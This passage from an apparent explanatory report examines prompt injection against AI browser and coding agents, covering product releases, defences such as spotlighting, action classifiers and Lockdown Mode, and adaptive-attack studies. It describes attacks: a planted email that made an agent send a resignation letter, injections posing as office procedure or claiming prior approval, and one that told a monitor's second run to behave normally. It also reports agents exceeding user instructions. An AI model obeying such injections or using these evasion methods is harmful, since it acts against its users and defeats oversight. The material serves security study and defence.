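Two months later, OpenAI went further in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post of 22 December that compared prompt injection to online scams and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Fortune (2025) reported the concession the next day, along with OpenAI's acknowledgement that agent mode "expands the security threat surface".

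A security update to Atlas prompted the post. OpenAI had trained an AI system to search for injections that worked on the agent, and the system had found a new class of them. In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacking system put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. After finding this attack, OpenAI trained the agent to resist others of the same kind.

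Stuckey had called prompt injection "unsolved," which left open the possibility of a solution, perhaps soon. In the December post, OpenAI described a contest it did not expect to end, in which it would try to find attacks before outsiders did and make them harder to carry out. The company still hoped to reduce the risk a great deal and repeated its aim of an agent as trustworthy as a colleague. But it gave no figure for how often attacks succeeded against the updated Atlas, so readers couldn't judge how far away that aim was.

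Comparing injections to scams is fair up to a point. People live with scams because banks, mail filters and their own caution stop most of them. But attackers can also deceive an agent, and it may act before its user has seen the message.

OpenAI therefore advised users to give the agent less freedom by keeping it logged out where possible, checking its confirmation requests carefully and avoiding instructions as broad as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed." But according to the release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas*, an update of 24 February 2026 made the agent more persistent at tedious work, such as going through hundreds of emails. A specific instruction makes that task safer, but the agent still has to read the emails, any of which could contain an injected instruction.

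### The products in 2026

By the end of 2025, anyone with a paid ChatGPT or Claude subscription could get an agent that browsed the web. The table lists the main releases up to then, with months counted from September 2022.

| Release | Months | What the agent could use | Who could use it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, October 2024 | 25 | Any program the developer gave it | Developers | Anthropic |
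| Operator, January 2025 | 28 | A browser on OpenAI's servers | Pro subscribers in the US | ITPro |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | 34 | Two browsers, a command line and connected accounts | Pro, Plus and Team subscribers | OpenAI |
| Claude in Chrome pilot, August 2025 | 35 | The user's browser, except blocked sites | 1,000 Max subscribers | Anthropic |
| Comet, free release, October 2025 | 37 | The user's browser | Anyone | Omnius |
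| Atlas agent mode, October 2025 | 37 | The user's browser and logged-in accounts | Plus, Pro and Business subscribers with a Mac | OpenAI |
| Claude in Chrome beta, November 2025 | 38 | The user's browser | All Max subscribers | Anthropic |
| Claude in Chrome, wider release, December 2025 | 39 | The user's browser | Pro, Team and Enterprise subscribers as well | Anthropic |

In July 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down the Atlas browser on 9 August, less than a year after launching it. The press gave commercial explanations. The Indian Express' *OpenAI to shut down ChatGPT Atlas browser* suggested that OpenAI had realised people did not necessarily want a separate AI browser. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) called the closure a reshuffle rather than a retreat from browsing.

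Its functions moved to other products. OpenAI introduced a ChatGPT extension for Chrome and a browser for agents that runs on OpenAI's servers. It also improved the browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app, which can log in to accounts and, unlike the Atlas agent at launch, download files. Google offers a similar side panel for Gemini in Chrome.

OpenAI's new agent, ChatGPT Work, draws on a person's existing tools and can run for hours without ongoing supervision, according to PPC Land. Ars Technica's reviewers recalled in *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026) that the Atlas agent had tended to stop after a few minutes. A longer run gives the agent time to read far more untrusted content before a person checks its work.

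Anthropic kept its extension and removed most of the remaining limits on who could have it. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* announced in 2026 that the extension had left its trial stage on all paid plans. The extension also needed less approval from the user. During the pilot, acting without asking had been an experimental option. Now a second program checked each action against the user's request, and Claude went ahead if the action passed. Anthropic lists "Automatically approve" as the default in the side panel of Cowork, its assistant for office work, though users can switch it off.

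Anthropic said better defences had given it the confidence for a general release. None of the attacks in its original test still worked against its newest models, so it replaced the test with stronger attacks by professional testers. With every safeguard on, those attacks never succeeded against Claude Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, and succeeded 0.3 per cent of the time against Claude Fable 5. Anthropic said all the successes were in low-severity scenarios, but it still calls prompt injection "a moving target".

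Anthropic also ran the stronger attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, with the best safeguards it had in November 2025, the month it opened the extension to all Max subscribers. Of the attacks that reached the model, 16.7 per cent succeeded.

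## What protections did the makers rely on?

OpenAI and Anthropic gave each of their agents several protections because neither company had one that worked every time. Some make the model less likely to follow an injected instruction, and the rest limit the damage when it does. For example, when Anna's assistant opens the stranger's email, the model's training might lead it to ignore the request for her password-reset emails. If the training fails, a separate check might still stop the assistant from sending them.

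| Protection | How it works | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Software alters untrusted text so that the model can recognise it | Lowers the chance of a hijack |
| Instruction hierarchy | Training teaches the model to put the developer above the user, and the user above retrieved text | Lowers the chance of a hijack |
| Adversarial training | The model trains on attacks that worked against it | Lowers the chance of a hijack |
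| Input classifier | A second model scans untrusted text before the agent reads it | Lowers the chance of a hijack |
| Action classifier | A second model checks a tool call before the software executes it | Limits the damage |
| Confirmation prompts and supervised modes | The user approves an action or watches the agent work | Limits the damage |
| Logged-out mode and blocked sites | The agent cannot reach the user's accounts, or certain websites | Limits the damage |
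| Link and image checks | Software looks for private data in a web address before loading it | Limits the damage |
| Lockdown Mode | Software switches off most connections to the outside | Limits the damage |

### Marking untrusted text

The simplest defence is to tell the model not to obey the text it is processing, as Riley Goodside did in his second translation prompt. Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) found in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* that such a warning made almost no difference to GPT-3.5 Turbo. They proposed also altering the untrusted text, a method they called spotlighting.

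They tried three versions. Delimiting puts a marker before and after the text. Datamarking replaces every space with a marker, so "the cat sat" becomes "the^cat^sat". Encoding converts the text into another form, such as base64, which looks like random letters and digits but which a capable model can read. In each version, the developer explains the alteration in the instructions and tells the model not to obey anything in the altered text. The model then answers in ordinary English.

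Datamarking cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo from about 50 per cent to 3 per cent when the model was summarising a document. But the attacks were simple instructions to reply with a particular keyword, and none of them targeted the marking.

Hines and colleagues advised against delimiting because an attacker who learns the developer's delimiter can type a closing one and continue outside the delimited text, much as a visitor to a vulnerable website can end the username early with a quotation mark. Datamarking, which puts markers in the spaces between words, fails if the attacker writes without spaces. The researchers suggested inserting markers at random points and choosing new markers for each request.

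Encoding can also backfire if applying it twice restores the original text. The ROT13 cipher does this because it moves each letter 13 places along the 26-letter alphabet. An attacker can submit an injection already in ROT13, and the software will turn it back into plain English. Base64 doesn't have this weakness, but GPT-3.5 Turbo made too many mistakes when reading it, so the researchers recommended it only for stronger models.

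Hines and colleagues compared spotlighting to an early repair to telephone networks. The networks carried control signals on the same line as voices, and the two sometimes interfered. Moving the control signals to higher frequencies prevented accidental interference, but people learned to imitate the tones and make free calls. The companies later sent control signals over a separate channel. The researchers saw no straightforward way to build such a channel into a language model, and they admitted that they didn't clearly understand why spotlighting helped.

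Google researchers later found a partial explanation when they tested a version for Gemini that inserted a marker every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the markers worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the phrases that trigger an attack, and would probably work less well in some languages. If so, they help more by disrupting the attack's wording than by showing the model which text is data.

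### Teaching the model whom to obey

OpenAI tried to train the model itself to rank instructions by their source. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give the most authority to the developer's system message, less to the user, and the least to tool outputs. OpenAI's gpt-oss models use a version of the same ranking.

The model was still supposed to follow instructions from those ranked below the developer if they fit the purpose the developer had set. A customer using a car-sales bot may ask it to speak Spanish, for example, but may not order it to sell a car for a dollar. The researchers produced training examples of both kinds. For acceptable instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed the parts at different ranks. The correct answer was the one the model would have given to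 the whole request. For unacceptable instructions, the correct answer was usually the one the model would have given without the instruction.

To make examples of indirect injection, they trained another model to insert instructions into search results and rewarded it when the instructions confused the target model. They then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as if the inserted instructions were not there. The training helped even against kinds of attack it had not included, such as injections in tools other than the browser. It also made GPT-3.5 Turbo refuse some harmless requests that resembled attacks.

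Wallace and colleagues simplified the problem by treating every instruction in a web page or tool result as unacceptable. That works when a user asks for a summary, but not when Anna asks the model to do whatever Maria asked for in her latest email. The researchers hoped to refine the rule later. They also said their models were "likely still vulnerable to powerful adversarial attacks", since training could make them less likely to obey the wrong party but couldn't rule it out.

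The hierarchy also depends on correct labels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training a model to trust the higher ranks gives an attacker more to gain from getting text into one of them. If the software around the model puts a stranger's words under the user's label, the training makes the model more likely to follow them. Even a correct label may not be enough. In experiments by Ye and colleagues, models registered retrieved text more strongly as user text when it simply stated that it came from the user.

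### OpenAI's automated attacker

In adversarial training, the developer collects attacks that work, trains the model to ignore them and looks for more. People can write the attacks, but that is slow, and OpenAI built a model to write attacks against its Atlas browser agent.

OpenAI trained this attacker by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. The company's post of December 2025 describes a loop, which OpenAI runs as follows:

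1. The attacker model proposes an injection meant to make the agent do something harmful, such as send an email the user doesn't want.
2. A simulator works out how the agent would behave if it came across the injection, and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker model studies the record, revises the injection and runs the simulation again. It can do this several times before settling on a final version.
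4. The success or failure of its attacks serves as feedback, so the attacker model improves with practice.
5. OpenAI trains the agent against the attacks, giving priority to those that still work, so that it learns to ignore them and do what the user asked. Engineers also use the records to improve the monitoring and other safeguards around the agent.

The updated agent then becomes the next target. OpenAI has an advantage over outside attackers at step 2, because it doesn't show the agent's full reasoning to the public. An outsider whose attack fails may not know why, while OpenAI's attacker model can find where the agent became suspicious.

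Earlier automated attackers had mostly found simple failures, such as an agent printing a certain phrase or making one wrong tool call. OpenAI said its new attacker could lead an agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and that it used strategies human testers had not come up with.

This loop produced the malicious email that led the agent to send a resignation letter instead of writing the out-of-office reply the user had asked for. The email was unrelated to the request, but the agent came across it while working on the task and took its instructions as genuine.

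OpenAI said the retrained agent recognised the injection in that email and asked the user what to do, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*. That is a much better result, but it still depends on the user making the right choice.

The method's weakness is that the agent learns only from attacks the attacker model finds. In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) showed how much this can matter by rewriting 48 attacks from a standard test so that the harmful request looked like part of the user's task and came after several reasonable steps. They kept the attacker's goal and the injection's location the same. A model trained to resist injections fell for 21 per cent of the rewritten attacks, compared with 6 per cent of the originals.

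Yang and colleagues were arguing for their own training method, which rewards an attacker for delaying the harmful step. The model they tested was trained on a fixed set of attacks, so the result may not apply to OpenAI's agent, whose attacker keeps changing and also looks for attacks that take many steps. Outsiders can't easily check, because they have no access to OpenAI's loop.

### Classifiers that scan what the agent reads

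An input classifier is a model that labels a web page or email as "injection" or "harmless" before the agent receives it. If it detects an injection, the software can remove the text, stop the task or warn the agent.

Classifiers work best when injections look different from ordinary text. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reported that the most effective attacks had come to resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through false stories and borrowed authority. One such email, which outside researchers had reported in 2025, looked like a routine follow-up about a company reorganisation. It included a request to send an employee's details to an outside address among ordinary tasks, and claimed that the reader's assistant already had permission. OpenAI wrote that classifiers usually miss attacks like this because spotting one is as hard as spotting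 a lie, often without the necessary context.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) reports a test of Prompt Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, on 8,400 emails. Some claimed an approval that the user had never given, while others had the same professional text without the claim. The classifier scored 0.59 at telling them apart, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. Determining whether an approval is real requires the user's instructions to the agent, not just the email.

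Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, uses an input classifier to scan files, web pages and other tool results for suspicious passages, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. When the classifier flags a passage, the software leaves it in place and adds a warning telling Claude to treat it with caution and remember what the user asked for. A false alarm therefore does little harm. But the warning is only more text in Claude's input, and a persuasive enough injection may still succeed.

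### Classifiers that check what the agent does

Auto mode also has a classifier for actions, which limits the damage after a hijack by deciding whether a tool call should run. Claude Code previously left that decision to the user.

Anthropic gives this classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes everything else the agent has read, so an injection on a web page can't reach the classifier directly. It also removes the agent's own explanations, in case a hijacked agent produces a convincing justification for a harmful action. A similar classifier in Anna's assistant would receive her request for a summary, followed by a call to search for password-reset emails. Even without the stranger's message, it could detect that Anna hadn't asked for this search.

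The check has two stages to save time. The first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking, and anything it flags goes to a slower second stage that reasons about the action. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops and prompts the user.

Claude can read files and edit those in the current project without a check by the classifier, on the grounds that reading changes nothing and a programmer can review the edits later. The classifier also isn't shown what Claude has read, so if Claude tries to cancel a particular job on a server, the classifier can't tell whether the job's number came from a reliable source.

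The classifier can also misjudge what the user has agreed to. Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, and it missed 17 per cent of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For instance, it could treat a request to tidy up a set of code changes as consent to overwrite the project's history. No attacker was involved in these cases, but one could exploit the same mistake with an injection that asks for something close to the user's task.

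### Confirmation prompts

Many agents pause before certain actions, such as sending an email, and show the user a description of the action to approve or reject. In some products the model itself triggers the pause, so an injection may be able to stop it from doing so, as Johann Rehberger's web page did with ChatGPT in 2023. If ordinary software enforces the pause, the attacker needs the user to approve the action.

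When an agent asks the user to approve an action, the user has to notice if the action doesn't belong to the task, usually without having read the page that caused it. Approving the action also makes the user partly responsible for it.

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how carefully people check what agents do. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most of the actions were probably harmless, so this figure alone proves little. But the same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude asked them to approve, so they were willing to disagree when they had a whole plan to consider. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

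Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who thought they were taking part in a general coding study. At some point in each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent among testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The auto mode classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

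The company used these results to justify replacing the prompts with its own product, which is a reason for caution. The testers may also have been less careful than usual, because they were working in a test environment with none of their own code at risk. Even so, 13.6 per cent is very low for commands meant to be obviously dangerous, and an attacker would normally make an injection look innocent.

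*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study from outside Anthropic, also found that weak user review was a factor in 105 of 290 reports about agents working with files. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of approval prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a script doesn't show the script's code.

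More approval prompts can even make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes a reviewer who has approved 300 routine actions and is ready to approve the next one without reading it, though they would probably have read it properly after only five requests. The argument rests on a mathematical model, not an experiment with people, but the decline among Anthropic's testers fits it.

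Most of this evidence comes from programming. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without a software background. Each person supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the person had requested. One group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

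They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of what the agent asked to do. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in this group. The group's rate of blocking such actions was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who had judged every action one at a time. The study included no injection, so it can't show how people would respond to an attacker, but it suggests that giving people more control over the prompts won't necessarily make them stricter.

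Programmers describe a similar problem. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 programmers and surveyed another 115. The programmers judged agents mainly by what they could inspect, such as changed files and logs, and were less sure what happened out of view. How closely they checked depended partly on how much they trusted the agent and how much time they had.

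OpenAI advises Atlas users to check each confirmation and avoid broad requests, which requires the kind of attention that these studies found to be scarce. The Decoder objected that OpenAI was shifting responsibility to its users. It argued that people can learn to recognise scams but can't repair a technical flaw in a model. The advice has some value because narrow requests give an attacker fewer openings, but it can't help a user who never learns that the agent has read something malicious.

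Anthropic decided to rely less on users' attention. On 14 August 2026 it began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and in late October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Auto mode's classifier is designed never to approve sending code or passwords to an outside party, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

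### Restricting what a hijacked agent can reach

Companies already have ways to limit the damage when an employee is deceived. OpenAI gives the example of a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to get one, so the company's software caps how much the worker can refund, which limits the loss when a lie succeeds.

Logged-out mode applies the same idea to a browser agent. Without access to Anna's accounts, a hijacked agent can't search her mail. But a working agent can't help with her mail either, so this protection is unavailable for many of the tasks people want an agent to do. Makers can also block certain sites, as Anthropic did with financial ones. The agent can still work elsewhere, but an injection on a permitted page can affect any other site the agent is allowed to use.

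Supervised modes, such as the pause on sensitive sites in Atlas, let the agent keep its access but require the user to watch. Willison compared the Atlas feature to driver assistance that requires both hands on the wheel. The software can detect whether a tab is open, but not whether anyone is paying attention.

### Checking links and images

Loading a link or an image can send private data to an attacker as part of the web address. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why the company didn't simply limit ChatGPT to a list of trusted sites. Many reputable sites forward requests to other addresses, which is how a researcher got data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot. A short list would also produce so many warnings that people would start clicking through them.

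OpenAI checks the exact address instead. A program called a crawler records the addresses it finds on the public web, as a search engine does. It has no access to anyone's conversations. When ChatGPT is about to load an address automatically, the software looks for it in the crawler's records. The address of an ordinary news article will probably be there, but one that an attacker has made up to hold the text of Anna's emails will not. If the address is missing, ChatGPT either tries a different site or shows Anna a warning.

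Some harmless addresses fail the check too. A link to a car search might show that the user lives in London, which could be useful to the search site but is still personal information. Some websites ask OpenAI not to catalogue them, so OpenAI asks users to confirm every link to those sites. These warnings bring back the problem of users who approve without reading.

The check protects only against data hidden in the address itself. It doesn't stop a page from misleading the agent or getting it to misuse another tool. In principle, a little information could leak even through public addresses, because an attacker who controls several of them can see which one the agent opened.

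By March 2026 OpenAI was calling the system Safe Url and also using it for bookmarks in Atlas and searches in Deep Research, ChatGPT's tool for long investigations. The company said training alone stopped most of the attacks it knew of. Safe Url was for the attacks that still succeeded in manipulating the model.

### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI went further in February 2026 with Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people at unusual risk, such as executives and security teams. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations, and in June the company began extending it to personal accounts. The setting limits ChatGPT to browsing stored copies of web pages, so page requests never leave OpenAI's network. Ordinary software enforces this limit, and nothing the model writes can lift it.

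Even with Lockdown Mode on, an injection in a stored page or an uploaded file can make ChatGPT give a wrong answer. OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, also warns that data might escape through connected apps, which company account administrators can leave on. The setting doesn't affect network access for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and people with personal accounts can turn it off for a single chat.

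OpenAI's Lockdown Mode deals with the risks of agent mode by disabling it, but OpenAI said most users didn't need Lockdown Mode. For them, it labeled certain features "Elevated Risk", including network access in Codex, and let them decide whether to use those features. It acknowledged that the risks "aren't yet fully addressed by the industry's safety and security mitigations".

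## How well do these protections hold when the attacker adapts?

Makers and researchers usually report how well a protection works as an attack success rate, the share of attempted injections in a test that make the agent do what the attacker wanted. OpenAI's 23 per cent figure for Operator was one such rate. These rates mean little without knowing how the test was run, because the tester chooses the attacks, the number of tries and what counts as an attempt.

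The way attacks are counted can greatly change the reported success rate. Gray Swan, a security company, runs public contests in which people try to make AI agents break their rules. Zou's talk on these contests, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, gives a success rate of 100 per cent but also one violation in every 25 chats. Both figures can be right if every agent eventually failed but each chat had only about a 4 per cent chance of making an agent break its rules.

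An agent can also score well by doing very little. An agent that refuses to open email will never obey instructions injected into an email, so a fair test also records how often the agent finishes the user's task.

### Static and adaptive tests

In a static test, the tester runs a fixed list of attacks, often one that other researchers have published. The developer of a defence may have trained the model on that list or on similar attacks. A real attacker targets a defence that is already in place and can keep changing the injection until something works. An adaptive test imitates that attacker, and its result depends on how good the imitation is.

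In November 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser against an automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each test environment. Without safeguards, 8.0 per cent of the attacks the model encountered succeeded. Anthropic's earlier safeguards reduced that only to 7.6 per cent, but its improved ones reduced it to 1.4 per cent. Later attacks by professional testers succeeded 16.7 per cent of the time, even against the best safeguards from that November.

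### What repeated attempts do to a small rate

Suppose an attacker can keep trying and each attempt succeeds with probability p, so it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker has about a 10 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and about 63 per cent in a hundred. To keep the chance over a hundred attempts to 1 per cent, the developer would have to reduce the chance per attempt to about 0.01 per cent, or one in 10,000.

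Results from real tests don't follow the formula exactly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported results from a Gray Swan benchmark that used very strong attacks. The middle column below applies the formula to the single-attempt success rate.

| Attempts | Expected if independent | Measured on Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
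| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The formula overestimates how often repeated attacks succeed because some scenarios are harder to attack than others. Suppose an agent always fails in one of ten scenarios and never fails in the other nine. A single attempt on a scenario picked at random has a 10 per cent chance of success. A hundred attempts on that same scenario still have a 10 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, because repeating an attack that can't work doesn't help.

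The formula can also predict too few successful attacks. It assumes that p stays the same, but an attacker who learns from each failure improves the odds of the next attempt.

### Twelve defences against a determined attacker

In October 2025, fourteen researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere published the broadest test of this kind, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025). They attacked 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaking. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

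The researchers used four kinds of attack. Gradient-based attacks use a model's internal calculations to work out which changes to the text would make the model more likely to produce the output the attacker wants. In the reinforcement learning attack, an attacker model is trained using a score for each of its attempts. The search attack uses a language model to rewrite a collection of injections, keeps the best ones, and rewrites those again. The fourth kind came from people, over 500 of whom entered an online competition. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work.

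| Defence | Approach | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text so that the model can tell what to obey | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO (for jailbreaks) | Adds a protective prompt found by optimisation | 98% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
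| Circuit Breakers (for jailbreaks) | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Input classifiers | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Input classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret trial task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

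Static attacks on spotlighting and prompt sandwiching had succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, the success rate rose from 2 per cent with static attacks to 96 per cent with adaptive ones. These tests used different tasks and models, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. The version of spotlighting that Nasr and colleagues describe uses delimiters, which Hines and colleagues had advised against, so the result is weaker evidence about Hines and colleagues' other two variants.

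Prompt sandwiching reminds the model of the user's request. One successful injection got around this by presenting the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete first, so the reminder gave the agent no reason to object. The injections that got past classifiers often read like office procedure, and a classifier strict enough to catch them would also flag a lot of legitimate email. MELON runs the agent a second time, only to summarise what it has read, and raises an alarm if the two runs match. The injection that beat it included an instruction to behave normally when summarising, so the runs differed and MELON raised no alarm.

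These attackers had advantages that a stranger emailing Anna would lack. In the classifier tests, the attacking program received the classifier's confidence score after every attempt. The researchers also set no tight limit on computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much computing power that would take. This is normal practice in security research, but it means that a 95 per cent rate describes what a capable attacker can eventually achieve, not the chance that the next malicious email will succeed.

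The human results make the findings harder to dismiss on those grounds. Participants had limited information and feedback, yet they produced 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching. On a selected set of scenarios, automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the participants between them beat every scenario.

Nasr and colleagues still thought classifiers were worth having, since they block careless attacks and take few resources to run. They were more critical of training a model on a fixed set of attacks. In image recognition, where researchers have studied the same problem for longer, adversarial training gave meaningful protection only when the developer kept generating new attacks during training, and even then only against the kinds of attack generated. OpenAI's loop for Atlas uses this more promising approach, unlike StruQ and MetaSecAlign.

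### Attackers who see only their successes

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested defences against a much weaker attacker, who doesn't know which defence the agent has or what the user will ask it to do. This attacker can plant text where the agent will read it and count the successes, for example by counting payments that arrive in an account.

A language model takes a ranked list of earlier injections with their scores, then generates a guess about the type of defence and a new injection. The software tests the new injection on several user requests and adds it to the list with its score. After a few rounds, the software returns the best injection found. Anyone who can pay for access to a good language model could do this.

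Ma and colleagues tested ten defences with five models. On an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, five defences kept the success rate of static attacks close to zero, but only Progent also held up against the adaptive attack. Progent restricts the agent's tool calls instead of trying to recognise injections. PIGuard, a classifier, blocked every static attack on that agent but let through 28.0 per cent of adaptive ones. It let through 71 per cent under the stronger attack used by Nasr and colleagues. The two tests used different set-ups, but they suggest that blocking every attack on a static list is weak evidence that a defence will withstand an adaptive attacker.

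Attacks also succeeded far more often when the user left the agent to do whatever the content required, as Anna does when she tells her assistant to do what Maria asked. Naming the action made attacks less successful, even if the agent still had to find the details in the content. This supports OpenAI's advice to avoid broad requests, although Ma and colleagues point out that people typically use agents to avoid spelling everything out.

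Adapting doesn't always make such a difference. *IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar attacker that also receives a description of why each attempt failed. On the InjectAgent benchmark, static attacks succeeded less than 4 per cent of the time against each of four models, and the adaptive attacker raised this to between 33 and 90 per cent. On AgentDojo, static attacks already succeeded 12 to 33 per cent of the time, and adaptive attacks succeeded 18 to 48 per cent of the time.

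Chen and colleagues also reported full success on 5 of 9 targets in Claude Code, which they ran with a model from another company, MiniMax, in place of Claude. The result shows that the program's built-in protections could not make up for that model's weaknesses, but it doesn't measure how well Claude itself resists attacks.

Some developers of defences now run adaptive tests. In *AttriGuard*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reported that static attacks never beat their defence and that adaptive attacks succeeded 6.6 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5 to 82.0 per cent for rival defences. This is better evidence than a static score, but it comes from the people who built the defence. Ma and colleagues note that a 2020 study in image recognition broke thirteen defences that had already been through adaptive tests.

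### More training attacks, weaker defence

If a static list of attacks is the problem, a developer might use a program to find thousands of new ones and train the agent on those. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined in *PIPETTE* whether finding more attacks leads to a better defence. They ran each of two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against two small open models on 560 practice tasks, then trained the models on every injection that worked.

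On Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69 per cent of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33 per cent and collected 4,282. The researchers trained each model in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by having it copy correct behaviour, and then attacked the trained models with three methods that neither tool had used. The table shows the number of tasks, out of 40, in which the most successful method hijacked the agent.

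| Model and training | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 19 | 11 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 10 |
| Llama-8B, copying | 8 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying | 5 | 6 |

In three of the four comparisons, the defence trained on the larger collection of injections was weaker. But only the first gap is wide, and on Llama-8B the two collections were almost the same size, at 1,783 and 1,671 injections. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* adds that the 40 tasks were ones where simple attacks had already succeeded against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The experiment is too small to establish that training on more attacks makes a defence worse, but it does give a reason to distrust a company that advertises how many successful attacks it trained on.

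The researchers attribute this to the tools repeating themselves. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it keeps earning rewards by rewording it. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these measure differences in wording. RL-Hammer could satisfy its variety measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

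To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model describe the strategy behind each injection, then reduced the descriptions to a set of basic strategies. Another model graded how well that set accounted for attacks from a separate source. For both tools, the grade stopped improving early in the run, even as the number of injections kept growing. Nobody has checked the grading model against human judgement, so the explanation is plausible but not settled.

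PIPETTE, the researchers' own system, gives the attack tool an extra reward when an injection works and uses a new strategy. Against the trained models, attackers who made about 250 attempts on each of the 40 tasks succeeded on 0 to 10 per cent of them, depending on the model and the attack. The trained Qwen3-4B also completed ordinary tasks slightly more often than the original model.

Some of the simpler defences left agents less able to complete their ordinary tasks. Llama-8B normally completed 40 per cent of these tasks, but only about 16 per cent after it had learned by copying. It may therefore have resisted attacks better partly because it was doing less of its job. PromptGuard, which discards any document it flags, blocked one attack on Qwen3-4B slightly more often than PIPETTE did. But during that attack, the agent finished the user's task only 16 per cent of the time with PromptGuard,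 compared with 58 per cent with PIPETTE.

### Public competitions

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute and Gray Swan held a public contest in which participants attacked agents from leading developers. Gray Swan reported that participants repeatedly got every model to carry out every type of bad behaviour in the contest. The result covers more than indirect injection because the rules counted policy violations in general.

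Between 15 and 50 per cent of the attacks also worked on other models, according to Zou. A company can block an account that makes hundreds of attempts on its agent, but that is less useful if the attacker can practise on a different model and bring over only the attacks that worked.

A second competition tested only indirect injection. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports 464 participants and more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models. An injection scored only if it made the agent do something harmful and kept the user from noticing. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 to 8.5 per cent. The rates would presumably have been higher if attacks that left visible signs had counted.

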